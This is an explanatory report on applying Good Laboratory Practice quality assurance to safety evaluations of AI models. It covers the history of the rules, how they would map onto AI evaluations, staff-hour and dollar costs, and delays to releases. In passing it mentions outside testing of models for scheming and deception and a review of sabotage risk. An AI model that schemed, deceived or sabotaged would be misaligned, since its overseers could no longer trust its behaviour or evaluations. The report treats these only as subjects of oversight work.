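# Cost, speed and fit of Good Laboratory Practice for evaluating frequently released AI models

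## What Good Laboratory Practice requires and how it would apply to AI evaluations

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is the quality system that regulators require for laboratory safety studies of drugs, pesticides, food additives and other chemicals. It governs how a laboratory plans, carries out, records and reports a study, and how it keeps the records. It covers "nonclinical" studies, which use animals, cells and other laboratory systems, while trials on people have separate rules. The United States made GLP law in 1978. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 industrialised countries, maintains the version that the World Health Organization adopted as the recognised international standard in its *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001).

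Companies that develop the most capable AI models run safety evaluations before they release a model. They test, for instance, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Drug and chemical companies were in much the same position in the early 1970s. They ran or paid for safety tests and sent the government reports that few outsiders could check. GLP-style assurance would apply a quality system like GLP's to the AI developer's evaluations.

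### Why regulators introduced it

The best-known case behind the rules is Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) puts its output at about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories. Wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Dead animals decomposed until pathologists could not use the tissue, and staff replaced them with live ones without recording it. An assistant toxicologist later testified that his superior made up missing numbers in the body-weight records "out of his head".

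In 1976 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies and began examining the others. A grand jury indicted four men in 1981, and in 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three of them of fraud. Rosner and Markowitz have both served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, the laboratory's largest customer. Their interpretation of Monsanto's motives therefore deserves some caution, but the convictions do not depend on it.

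None of this showed in the finished reports, which looked rigorous, and that matters for the design of GLP. FDA's inspectors found less serious versions of the problem elsewhere. FDA's *Part I*, a background page on its inspection programme, explains that some safety studies of the 1970s had not followed acceptable practice and that the agency could not always trust their data. FDA issued the GLP rule on 22 December 1978, and it took effect in June 1979.

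### One study from protocol to archive

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) applies GLP to studies that support an application for a research or marketing permit, and excludes basic exploratory work. Whether a study needs GLP depends on its purpose, not its length. In FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), the agency told companies that even a short test, not just a two-year study, needs GLP if the company will submit the result as evidence of safety. The same test is exempt if it is used to pick the best of several candidate drugs. A trial run to find suitable doses is also exempt, provided the laboratory labels it as one.

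Suppose a company wants to feed a new drug to rats for 90 days. The laboratory's management first names a study director, a scientist who has overall responsibility for the study and is its "single point of study control". The study director prepares the protocol, a written plan that sets out the purpose, the substance, the animals, the doses, the measurements, the steps against bias and the statistical methods. OECD's *Quality Assurance and GLP* (2022) recommends that the quality assurance unit, whose members have no part in the study, check the plan for completeness, clarity and consistency before the experiment begins. The company approves the protocol, and the study officially starts on the date the study director signs it. The quality assurance unit enters the study on a master schedule of everything the laboratory has under way, which makes it harder to hide a study with unwelcome results.

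The laboratory, or the company that supplies the drug, then establishes the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the drug. Technicians dose and weigh the animals according to standard operating procedures, which are written instructions for routine work. They record each observation promptly, with the date and their signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original legible and give a reason. These first records are the raw data, which FDA defines as whatever is necessary to reconstruct the study and evaluate its report. If the study director changes the protocol during the study, the director must give the reason in a signed and dated amendment, which the quality assurance unit checks as it checked the original protocol.

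The unit also inspects work in progress. It identifies the critical phases, the steps on which the study's validity most depends, and watches them. For routines that recur across many studies, it may instead inspect the procedure from time to time, which OECD calls a process-based inspection. The inspector signs a record of what he or she saw and immediately reports any serious problem to the study director and management. The unit may not approve deviations from the plan or correct data.

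At the end of a study, the study director drafts the final report, and the quality assurance unit makes its most laborious check, comparing the draft with the protocol, the procedures and the raw data. The unit then signs a statement, included in the report, that gives the dates when it inspected the study and reported its findings. OECD also asks the unit to confirm that the report reflects the raw data. The study director signs the report, which completes the study, and transfers the protocol, raw data, specimens and report to an archive with a named keeper and restricted access. FDA requires these records to be kept for two to five years, depending on what happens to the study. If someone later finds a mistake, the study director must issue a signed amendment rather than replace the report, and under OECD's guidance the quality assurance unit inspects the amendment too.

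### Sound conduct and valid methods

These requirements give readers good reason to believe that a report accurately describes what the laboratory did. In *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities*, Henry and Conrad (2007) describe the benefit as assurance that the experimenters followed their protocol, took the measurements they claim to have taken, and reported the results accurately. They add that GLP does not by itself ensure that others can reproduce the work or that anyone will interpret the data correctly. They acknowledge these limits even though they worked for the American Chemistry Council, the trade body of an industry that relies on GLP studies.

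*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, written about the plastics chemical bisphenol A, argues that GLP creates only a semblance of reliable science. It says GLP specifies nothing about the quality of the research design, the skill of the technicians, the sensitivity of the measurements or whether the methods are out of date. This slightly overstates the problem, because FDA's rule does require trained and experienced staff and a protocol that describes its methods for controlling bias. But the paper is right that the rule doesn't test whether the design is good. *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009), written from five industry associations in reply to criticism of this kind, calls GLP "indispensable" to confidence in safety studies. The two positions can both be true, since a trustworthy record is necessary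 for trusting a conclusion but far from sufficient.

In toxicology, the assurance that a method is valid comes largely from test guidelines rather than from GLP. Henry and Conrad describe test protocols that regulators have validated and chosen after long review. *Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* cites a grading scheme that gives its highest reliability grade to studies that follow both internationally accepted test guidelines and GLP. AI evaluation has little that could serve as such guidelines yet, so a developer that adopted GLP now would be doing so largely without the validated methods that accompany it in toxicology.

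A developer might ask a model 300 questions about virology and report that it answered 40% correctly. GLP-style assurance could establish that there were 300 questions, that nobody dropped the awkward ones, that the pass mark did not change after the results came in, and that the 40% was calculated correctly. But this would not show that the questions measure anything that matters to a would-be attacker. They might test textbook recall when the hard part of the work is laboratory skill, and a better prompt might have doubled the score. A quality assurance unit could therefore approve the whole report in good faith even if its conclusion that the model is safe to release were wrong.

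GLP also does not dictate how a laboratory words its conclusions. Rosner and Markowitz describe a 1975 draft in which Industrial Bio-Test called one of Monsanto's chemicals "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager objected, and the phrase became "does not appear to be carcinogenic". GLP would only have required the laboratory to keep the underlying data where an inspector could find them and one scientist to sign the report. This gap matters for AI evaluations because the developer is usually both the customer and the laboratory, an arrangement that FDA's rule expressly allows.

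### A dangerous-biology evaluation under GLP

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help a person with little training plan work on a dangerous pathogen. The developer gives the model a set of planning and troubleshooting tasks, has expert biologists or a second AI model grade the answers, and compares the scores with those of an earlier, already released model. The elements of GLP would apply to this evaluation roughly as follows.

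| GLP element | Rat feeding study | Biology evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test article (the thing under test) | A batch of the drug, with identity and purity on record | The exact model and configuration |
| Control article | A comparison substance | The earlier model |
| Test system | The rats | The tasks and the software that presents them |
| Dose | Milligrams per kilogram, and how often | Attempts per task, tools and computing budget |
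| Protocol | Purpose, design, measurements, statistics | The same, plus prompts, grading rules and the score that would trigger stronger safeguards |
| Study director | One named toxicologist | One named evaluator who signs the report |
| Standard operating procedures | Animal care, dosing, necropsy | Running the test software, grading, handling hazardous text, dealing with crashed runs |
| Calibrated equipment | Scales and analysers | The grading model, checked against expert graders |
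| Raw data | Weight sheets, instrument output | Full transcripts, tool logs and individual grades, failed runs included |
| Quality assurance unit | Staff with no part in the study | Staff outside the evaluation team who trace reported scores back to transcripts |
| Final report | Signed, with the unit's statement | The same, behind any summary the developer publishes |
| Archive | Records, tissue and reserve samples of the drug | Transcripts, code, prompts and a stored copy of the model |

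Some rows are easier to satisfy for AI evaluations than for laboratory studies. Software can log every exchange with the model automatically, so the record doesn't depend on a technician's handwritten notes. OECD's guidance already covers this kind of record. In an August 2026 answer about databases, OECD asks a laboratory to show that it can trace processed data back to the raw data and fully reconstruct every processing step. For the biology evaluation, that means tracing the 40% figure back to the 300 graded transcripts behind it.

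Other rows are harder. A batch of a drug sits in a labelled jar, while "the model" may be a set of weights plus instructions, filters and tools that different teams adjust separately, so that saying exactly what the evaluators tested takes real work. The quality assurance staff would need clearance to read hazardous material and enough biology to follow it. (OECD expects them to understand the basic concepts of the work they monitor, and to call in a specialist where they do not.)

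The test system is the part of Good Laboratory Practice that fits AI evaluations least well. In toxicology, the laboratory gives a drug to a rat and measures how the rat responds. In an automated evaluation, the model is both the thing being tested and the thing that responds. A trial in which the developer recruits novices and has half of them work with the model and half without it is closer to the toxicology study, because the developer measures how people respond to the model. But FDA's definition of a nonclinical study excludes human subjects, so the closest standard for such a trial would be good clinical practice, the corresponding standard for drug trials on people. A developer that wanted to cover all its biology evaluations would have to borrow from both standards.

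GLP's distinction between pivotal and exploratory work applies easily to AI evaluations, and it is probably the most useful part of the rule for a developer short of time. Evaluators try out prompts, tools and unfinished task sets throughout a model's training, and under GLP's logic none of this exploratory work needs a protocol or an inspection. The developer would spend staff hours on the full requirements only for pivotal evaluations, whose results it will cite to justify a release or a choice of safeguards.

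### Internal unit, external audit and government approval

People who object to "GLP for AI" are often objecting to different things. A quality assurance unit consists of the organisation's own staff, or contractors, who monitor each study as it happens and report to the study director and management. In an external inspection, outsiders visit to check whether the laboratory, including its quality assurance unit, works as it should. Approval before release is a government's decision on whether a product may go on sale. Drug regulation has all three, but one is not always a condition of another. In 1979, FDA said that a GLP inspection would not automatically become a condition of approval for the highest-risk class of medical devices.

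The agency's inspectors may see the internal unit's procedures and the dates of its inspections, but the rule exempts the unit's findings from routine inspection and copying. OECD lets national authorities read the unit's reports occasionally to verify that the unit is working, but warns inspectors never to use them as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. These limits are probably meant to keep the unit candid, since it would soon write less down if all its notes went to the regulator.

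An AI developer may fear that outsiders would see model weights or dangerous biological detail. That is a serious objection to external audit, but it hardly applies to an internal unit, whose staff work inside the company's own security. The complaint that a government office could not judge a new model in time, or would delay its release, is about approval, not about whether someone independent should compare the evaluation report with the transcripts. The suspicion that a company is "marking its own homework" does apply to the internal unit, and it is the best argument for adding the external inspection.

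GLP has force in laboratories because FDA can refuse to consider a study from a facility that does not allow FDA inspection, and can disqualify a facility whose breaches have undermined its studies. A developer that voluntarily set up a separate quality assurance unit would get the internal discipline, but without the threat of these penalties. It is unclear whether the unit would survive the first time it seriously objected to a launch date.

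### What AI developers have now

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent account of assurance inside AI companies. A quality assurance unit follows individual studies, while the related function of internal audit reports to a company's board and examines how the whole organisation manages risk, usually on a one-year plan. Gomez and colleagues argue that internal audit can play a central role in safety governance if a company designs it deliberately for frontier AI. To help developers decide whether and how to set up such a function, they weigh the options for what it should examine, who should staff it, how often it should audit and what information it should see. They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because this combines independence with control over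 secrets.

They also rate audits at different levels. Audits of models, including whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect real behaviour, give the most direct view of the danger, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and interfere most with releases. Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release, are cheap and durable but can fail to reflect what the technology does. These ratings are judgements drawn from auditing standards and published work, and nobody has yet measured them at an AI company. GLP-style assurance would be among the more expensive kinds, but it would check only whether the evaluation took place as reported, which is narrower than what a model-level audit covers.

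Gomez and colleagues list two kinds of assurance that existed by December 2025. First, developers commission outside evaluations. METR, an independent research organisation, tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests them for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests their skill at cyberattacks. Second, developers hold general security certificates. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of assurance over the companies' internal controls or over compliance with their own safety frameworks, the published policies that set stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, calls for them to assign responsibility for this sort of assurance but does not specify how to organise it.

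Compared with GLP, outside review of AI evaluations involves a lot of opinion and little checking of records. When METR reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed set of assumptions and mostly did not inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. There may have been good security reasons for that, but it is the opposite of GLP's central check, in which someone independent compares the raw data with the report. Developers surely have some of GLP's other elements in some form, since they write test plans, keep logs and publish reports. But readers of those reports generally cannot tell whether anyone signed the plan before the first run, or whether anyone outside the evaluation team reviewed the logs.

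Gomez and colleagues do not include a GLP quality system in their list of arrangements. This is weak evidence about adoption, because they were surveying assurance in general and a company could run such a system without announcing it. The list also does not show whether anyone has formally proposed GLP for AI evaluations.

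## Estimating the cost in staff hours and money

An AI developer estimating the cost of GLP-style assurance has to start with figures from laboratories, which have worked under GLP for decades. FDA estimates the hours its GLP rule requires, because US law makes federal agencies account for the paperwork they impose. A few research institutes have also published what they spent on a quality system. These figures suggest tens of staff hours per study, plus a set-up cost that can reach several hundred thousand dollars. A developer that runs only a few pivotal evaluations a year may find the set-up cost harder to justify than the hours.

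### Hours per study

FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2023) estimates that 300 respondents complete 18,075 GLP studies a year. By its figures, they spend 517,849 hours on reporting and 786,308 hours on recordkeeping, a total of 1,304,157 hours, or about 72 hours per study. The average respondent runs about 60 studies a year and spends about 4,350 hours on this reporting and recordkeeping, roughly the working time of two full-time staff.

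FDA lists the hours by section of the rule. Grouped by task and divided by the number of studies, they come out as follows.

| Task | Hours a year, all respondents | Hours per study |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | 499,774 | 27.7 |
| Retention of records | 294,255 | 16.3 |
| Quality assurance unit | 291,001 | 16.1 |
| Protocol | 150,878 | 8.3 |
| Identifying, handling and mixing the test article | 50,248 | 2.8 |
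| Operating procedures, staff records, equipment, animal care | 18,001 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,304,157 | 72.2 |

Any competent laboratory would do much of this work without GLP, including writing a plan and a report and storing its data, so 72 hours overstates what the rule adds. The quality assurance unit's 16 hours are the clearest addition. Xiaoxia Li, a toxicologist at the testing company WuXi AppTec, told the trade publication Outsourcing Pharma that the lack of a quality assurance unit is the main difference between a non-GLP study and a GLP one.

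The protocol figure, however, looks too low. FDA counts only 4,614 protocols a year, about one for every four studies, although its rule requires an approved protocol for each study. FDA doesn't explain the gap, but laboratories may reuse a standard protocol for routine tests, and FDA may count only the new ones. If so, a study takes about 64 hours with a reused protocol and about 97 with a new one, because each protocol FDA counts takes 32.7 hours. The higher figure is the safer guide for a developer putting a kind of evaluation under formal assurance for the first time.

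FDA says it based these numbers on its experience with the programme and on "informal communications with respondents". It invited comments in August 2023 and received one, about language translation, which did not dispute the hours. FDA was already using 300 laboratories and 60.25 studies per laboratory in 2016, so it probably did not recount the studies for the 2023 notice. The Federal Register's *04/30/2026 Issue* (2026) lists a further notice on GLP paperwork, and PolicyRisk's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026), a commercial summary, gives the same totals. The 72 hours are therefore an official working assumption that has gone largely unchallenged, and the second digit may not be reliable.

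The estimate also covers only paperwork. FDA assumes no capital, operating or maintenance costs, which leaves out archive space, software and outside consultants. The estimate is an average over 18,075 studies, and individual studies vary widely, since a two-year cancer study in rats must generate far more to check than a skin test that lasts a few days.

### Converting the hours into money

*Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016), FDA's economic analysis of a stricter version of GLP, values an hour of a manager's time at $105.60, a scientist's at $79.80 and a filing clerk's at $28.84. These rates are twice the wages, to cover benefits and overheads. FDA assumes that clerks do a quarter of the reporting work and three quarters of the recordkeeping. If managers do the rest, applying FDA's rates to the 2023 hours gives a cost of about $4,600 per study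 in 2014 prices. FDA does not publish this total.

An AI developer would pay more per hour, because few of its records need a filing clerk and its quality assurance staff would need specialist knowledge and clearance. Suppose everyone involved costs $250 an hour, including salary and overheads. The quality assurance unit's 16 hours would then cost about $4,000 per evaluation, and the full 97 hours about $24,000. The added cost would be near $4,000 for a developer that already plans, logs and reports its evaluations carefully, and closer to $24,000 for one that works from informal notes, although part of that would pay for work it should have been doing anyway.

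An AI evaluation would also need fewer hours for some tasks. It would not involve mixing a test substance into rat feed, a task to which FDA assigns over 31,000 hours a year, and software can store transcripts with little clerical help. Checking could take longer. If an evaluation has 300 short answers and a reviewer needs three minutes to trace each grade back to its transcript, the tracing takes 15 hours, nearly the whole allowance for the quality assurance unit. A model that works for hours on a hacking task produces a much longer transcript, so the unit would have to check a sample.

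It would be hard to work out the cost of GLP from testing companies' price lists. Li says that a separate quality assurance unit adds time and expense, but she doesn't give a price. She also says that non-GLP studies are usually shorter and use fewer animals, for example running for seven days instead of 28. The price difference between two such studies would mostly come from the smaller experiment. Her company sells both kinds, which is another reason to be careful with the comparison.

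### The stricter rule FDA proposed in 2016

FDA's 2016 analysis estimated the added cost of expanding GLP, not the total cost of following it. The proposal would have required a fuller quality system, with more duties for management, more documentation and a wider range of products covered. FDA estimated that laboratories and the companies that hire them would pay an additional $34.4 million to $69.3 million a year, averaged over ten years at a 7% discount rate. Divided among 2,193 sponsors, the companies that commission studies, that is roughly $16,000 to $32,000 each a year.

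The range is a poor measure of uncertainty, because most of the money is for yearly reporting and recordkeeping, and in both categories the upper estimate is exactly double the lower. One item also looks inflated. FDA assumes that each sponsor would document 100 approvals of protocols and amendments a year, at an hour each, for a total of $10.5 million. That is about 219,000 approvals, or twelve for every study in FDA's own count. FDA asked for data on this assumption.

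The analysis is more useful for its estimates of individual tasks. FDA expected a laboratory to need 15 to 33 hours to write a new standard operating procedure, 4 to 11 hours to update an existing one, and 5 to 23 hours to train each member of staff. An existing GLP laboratory would face a one-time cost of about $19,000 to $52,000 to read the rule, revise 12 procedures, write ten more and train people. A developer that needed 20 new procedures would spend 300 to 660 hours writing them, or $75,000 to $165,000 at the hypothetical rate of $250 an hour.

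FDA expected the stricter rule to produce better and more reliable data, but said it lacked the information to quantify the improvement and asked the public for help. Its analysis therefore cannot show whether the stricter rule would have been worth its cost, let alone whether GLP as a whole is. FDA also assumed perfect compliance, so the analysis leaves out the cost of inspections and disqualifications.

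### Starting from nothing

Existing GLP laboratories have already paid for the expensive part, which is building a quality system. *Costs of Implementing Quality in Research Practice* (Littrell, Stoeger and colleagues, 2019) describes two research institutes that had no quality system and built one. One is a University of Kentucky group that uses magnetic resonance imaging to guide drug delivery into the brains of large animals. Companies that had worked with the group on early research wanted it to run their GLP safety studies as well.

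Meeting the GLP requirements cost the group an estimated $623,000 over three years. About $324,000 of this (52%) paid for staff time spent writing methods and doing other administration. Another 47% paid for consultants, who compared the group's practice with the rule, and for training quality assurance staff. The remaining 1% paid for equipment maintenance and testing. After that, upkeep averaged about $56,000 a year, or 9% of the set-up cost.

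The upkeep figure is probably a poor guide for a busy organisation. Littrell and colleagues report that yearly spending on consultants and the quality assurance unit fell to about 1% of its initial level, which works out at around $3,000. At FDA's rate for managers, that would cover quality assurance for fewer than two studies. Either the group ran very few GLP studies in a normal year or some of the salaries came from another budget.

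The group's funding from industry contracts rose from $3.5 million in the six years before the system existed to $7.3 million in the following six. People who run the programme made this before-and-after comparison, and contracts might have grown anyway. But GLP plausibly helped, because a drug company cannot use a laboratory without GLP for the studies it submits to FDA. An AI developer has no comparable group of customers who require GLP.

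The other institute is the German Mouse Clinic in Munich, where about 50 people examine mice with altered genes. It adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard for any kind of organisation. ISO 9001 does not require GLP's independent inspection of each study, so the clinic's figures can help estimate only the surrounding management system. Adopting the standard took two years and a full-time quality manager, after which a project manager took over half-time. The certifying body charged about €6,500 for the first certification, €3,000 for each yearly check and €5,000 for recertification in the fourth year. Document management software cost about €2,200 a year.

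Nearly all of the cost was therefore salaries rather than outside fees. The half-time post is close to what FDA's figures imply for a GLP laboratory, where the quality assurance unit spends about 970 hours a year on an average of 60 studies. The two systems differ enough that the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that an established quality function in a medium-sized organisation need not be large.

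The clinic also kept its costs down by certifying only its standard screening work at first. It left out exploratory research, partly because its scientists feared losing their freedom to experiment. A developer could similarly apply GLP-style assurance only to pivotal evaluations.

### Fixed costs and the number of studies

Some of these costs hardly depend on how much testing an organisation does. It needs procedures, trained staff, an archive and an independent unit before it can run any study properly. Each study then adds the cost of its protocol, inspections, audit and signed report. If the fixed costs are F dollars a year, each study adds v dollars, and the organisation runs n studies a year, the average cost per study is F/n + v.

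In Kentucky's figures, the cost per study depends heavily on n. Spreading the set-up cost over five years and adding the yearly upkeep gives a fixed cost of about $181,000 a year. With 60 studies a year, that adds $3,000 to each, which is less than the $4,600 of paperwork. With six studies a year, it adds $30,000 to each, which is far more than the paperwork. Five years is an arbitrary choice, and Kentucky may not be typical, but the pattern would hold under other assumptions.

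AI developers may well be at the expensive end of this range, because they use relatively few evaluations to justify a release. But frequent releases would lower the average cost per study, as long as the developer doesn't have to rewrite its procedures for each model. A developer that evaluates ten models a year under the same procedures spreads its fixed costs over more studies than one that evaluates two. Rapid change in models is usually an argument against formal assurance, but in this respect it is an advantage.

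### What FDA's inspectors find

First, the money pays for a record that an inspector can check. FDA reports that it carried out 37 GLP inspections in fiscal year 2024. In 17 of them (46%), inspectors issued a Form 483, which lists the objectionable conditions they saw. Some quality assurance units had failed to watch critical phases of a study or to report problems to management and the study director. Some study directors had left protocol deviations out of the final report. At least one laboratory had corrected a report without issuing an amendment.

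A Form 483 can list fairly small faults, whereas FDA's worst inspection classification is for substantial non-compliance. In the 2016 analysis, the share of inspections that ended in this classification ranged from 2% to 12% a year between 2007 and 2012. Over the whole period, it was about 20 of 309 inspections, or 6% to 7%.

These results do not show how many bad studies GLP prevents, because FDA may pick laboratories that it already suspects and there is no group of similar laboratories without GLP for comparison. They can reasonably be read as evidence for or against GLP. A critic could point out that after more than 40 years of GLP, backed by legal penalties, nearly half of the inspected laboratories still had faults worth writing down, including faults in the quality assurance units responsible for catching them. A defender could answer that inspectors found the faults because GLP had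 forced the laboratories to keep records, and that the serious failures were uncommon.

Severe public penalties also seem to be rare for laboratories. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that FDA issued ten warning letters in 2025 under the programme that inspects both laboratories and trials on people. All ten went to investigators who run trials on people. An earlier exception was Valley Biosystems, a Californian laboratory that FDA cited for poor training, unreliable data, inadequate reports and ignoring its own animal welfare procedures (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA blasts California firm for multiple GLP issues involving nonclinical studies*).

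FDA conducts 37 inspections a year across some 300 laboratories, so it would inspect an average laboratory about once every eight years. The laboratory's own quality assurance unit therefore does most of the daily checking under GLP and bears most of the cost.

### The price of repeating a study

A quality system also pays for itself when it prevents a wasted study. Littrell and colleagues give a small example from the Mouse Clinic. Before the clinic had a quality system, it had to confirm the identity of some mice, and a partner sent new tissue samples. The list matching samples to mice was on someone's personal device, where the team couldn't reach it, so the analysis was more than four weeks late. The clinic now barcodes each sample and keeps such lists in a shared folder.

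Littrell and colleagues cite an estimate that irreproducible preclinical research costs the United States over $28 billion a year. The estimate assumes that half of the research cannot be reproduced, and it counts variation in results as well as outright failure. GLP would recover only part of that sum, because much of the irreproducibility comes from poor study design and analysis. They also cite a 1992 estimate for clinical laboratories that quality failures accounted for 25% of operating costs and efforts to achieve quality for 10%. Those figures are old and come from a different kind of laboratory.

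Whether assurance pays in this narrow sense depends on the price of the study. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts a skin irritation test at about €2,200 and a repeated-dose study at about €316,000. Spending $4,600 on paperwork for the repeated-dose study is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of having to repeat the study by one or two percentage points. The same paperwork would cost more than rerunning the skin irritation test, although a test that cheap presumably needs fewer than the average 72 hours.

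GLP also saves companies from repeating a study that was perfectly good. Under OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data, governments accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed both GLP and OECD's test guidelines. OECD estimates that its chemicals programme, of which this system is the main part, saves governments and industry a net €309.5 million a year. Pesticides account for most of it. OECD assumes that companies launch 11 new pesticides a year, that the tests for each cost €21.5 million, and that each goes on sale in 3.5 regions of the world. It then assumes that, without the common system, each additional region would reject 35% of the data and require new tests:

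11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 additional regions × 0.35 = €206.9 million a year

The 35% comes from a survey of the industries concerned, and the result is proportional to it. If regions would reject only 20% of the data, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. OECD calls its own assumption conservative, on the grounds that governments would be unlikely to accept as much as 65% of data produced by different methods. It is also assessing its own programme. Even so, the costs it sets against the savings are only €8.4 million a year, so the programme would look worthwhile under much less favourable assumptions. (Those costs are for meetings and officials. They do not include what laboratories spend on following GLP.)

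The saving comes from combining common test methods, GLP and an agreement between governments to accept the results. An AI developer that adopted GLP alone would not get this saving. It would also need several governments or large customers to want the same evaluation and agree to accept one properly documented version. Otherwise it might have to repeat the evaluation for each of them, however good its records were.

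### The price of the AI evaluation itself

AI evaluations probably vary in price as much as toxicology tests do, from automated question sets to trials in which novices work for weeks with or without the model. An evaluation that reuses an existing protocol would need about 64 hours of GLP work, or $16,000 at $250 an hour. If an automated test cost $1,000 to run and a human trial cost $500,000, the GLP work would cost 16 times as much as the test but add only about 3% to the cost of the trial. These two prices are invented, but the difference would matter unless the real ones were much closer together.

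Cost is therefore a weak objection to GLP-style assurance for expensive evaluations, but a serious one for cheap evaluations if the developer treats every test as a separate study. The developer can avoid most of the expense by grouping automated tests that address the same question, such as whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, under one protocol and one final report.

The saving from avoided repeats is also smaller for AI. A developer that loses the records of an automated test can usually rerun it for little money if it has kept the model, whereas a laboratory that loses the records of a rat study may have to start again with new rats. The main financial reason to assure cheap AI evaluations is therefore to avoid wrong decisions, such as releasing a model with weak safeguards because someone miscalculated a score. FDA could not put a price on the equivalent benefit for drugs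 and chemicals, even with decades of inspections to draw on.

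## Estimating the delay

Most GLP toxicology studies last three to six months, according to *Preclinical GLP Toxicology Studies*, a page from Charles River, a large testing company. Those months include dosing animals and examining their tissues, which an AI evaluation doesn't involve, so a developer that changes its models every few weeks can't rule out GLP-style assurance from that figure alone. The developer needs to know how much the quality system by itself would delay a release decision. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but the order of the steps and a few documented durations allow a rough estimate.

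### The calendar of a 28-day rat study

A 28-day study is one of the shorter animal studies that companies run under GLP. A test guideline sets the dosing period, as in eCFR's *TSCA Repeated dose 28-day oral toxicity study in rodents*, a US rule for industrial chemicals. A laboratory would therefore need the 28 days under any quality system. FDA also asks for the rats to have at least five days to acclimatise before the first dose. Some studies need much longer, and a Charles River planning chart adds six weeks for delivery, acclimatisation and surgery if the laboratory has no suitable animals in house.

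If a 28-day study takes three to six months in all, dosing and acclimatisation take about five weeks and everything else takes eight to 21 weeks. Some of that other time is spent before dosing, because the laboratory has to write the protocol, get it approved and check the test article. In studies for the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, the laboratory may not dose any animal until the institute has approved a report on the substance's identity, purity, stability and preparation (Roberts and Stout, 2023, *Report Formats and Guidance*). A careful laboratory would do most of this chemistry without GLP, but dosing must also wait for the formal approval.

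After the last dose, pathologists examine the tissues, statisticians analyse the data and the study director drafts the report. The most useful published breakdown of this stage is for a much larger experiment, the two-year cancer study in rats. Writing from the drug industry, Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues (2024) report in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* that such a study can take up to four years. Companies usually book the laboratory at least a year ahead, dosing takes two years, and the work after dosing takes a year or longer. That work includes examining more than 40 tissues from each of 500 to 700 animals, or at least 20,000 samples. It also includes the quality assurance review, which the paper doesn't time separately, but the review is probably a small part.

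The best evidence that GLP itself causes delay is in FDA's *Content and Format of Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs) for Phase 1* (1995). A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send FDA the results of its animal studies. Most companies believed FDA would accept only final, fully quality-assured reports. FDA noted that turning unaudited drafts into final reports often delayed these applications by "several months". That is as long as the rest of a 28-day study takes.

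Quality assurance work can account for only a little of that time. In its paperwork estimate, FDA allots the quality assurance unit an average of 16 hours per study, and some of those hours go to inspections before a draft exists. Most of the delay was probably waiting, such as for an auditor to become free or a scientist to answer a query. An AI developer may struggle to cut this waiting, because drug companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry and their reports still took months.

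| Stage of a 28-day study | Documented duration | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol approval | Not measured; about 33 staff hours for a new protocol | Study design and GLP |
| Test article preparation | Not measured; must finish before dosing | Chemistry, with GLP records |
| Acclimatisation | At least 5 days | Biology |
| Dosing | 28 days | Biology |
| Laboratory analysis | Not measured separately | Analysis |
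| Draft report | Not measured separately | Analysis |
| Audit, corrections and signature | Often "several months" together in 1995 | GLP, mostly waiting |

The total length of a GLP study is therefore a poor guide to how long GLP would delay an AI evaluation. An automated evaluation has no equivalent of the five weeks of work with the rats, and software can collect and grade thousands of answers in far less time than pathologists need to examine thousands of tissues. A trial in which people work with a model for weeks would take that long with or without GLP. The main concern is the bottom row of the table.

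### When quality assurance delays a release

The critical path is the chain of steps whose total duration sets the earliest possible release date. A quality assurance step delays the release only if it lies on that path, meaning that it can't overlap with other work the developer has to do anyway. For example, an inspector who watches the graders at work adds staff hours but doesn't delay the release, as long as the graders don't have to stop for the inspector.

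Much GLP work can overlap with other work. In *A regulatory compliant short-term oral toxicity study*, a 28-day GLP study in rats, quality assurance staff reviewed the study plan, various phases of the work, some recurring activities and the report. Only the review of the report had to wait for the results. Vahle and colleagues describe similar planning on a larger scale, in which drug companies coordinate the two-year cancer study with their other departments so that it will not delay the application to sell the drug.

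An AI developer could sort the steps like this.

| Before the model is ready | During the evaluation | After the last result |
|---|---|---|
| Write procedures and train staff | Record the exact model and configuration | Trace the last scores back to the transcripts |
| Draft, check and approve the protocol | Inspect critical steps, such as grading | Compare the draft report with the protocol and data |
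| Test the software and the grading model | Review amendments and deviations | Correct errors and check the corrections |
| Prepare the analysis code and a report template | Audit each batch of transcripts as it finishes | Sign the quality assurance statement and the report |

The steps in the left-hand column cause no delay if the developer finishes them before the evaluators get the model. If the protocol is still waiting for approval when the model arrives, each day of waiting may push back the release. Most steps in the middle column cause no delay either. The exception is recording the model and configuration, which should happen before the first run, just as a laboratory checks a drug before dosing. Recording should be quick if the engineers already know these details.

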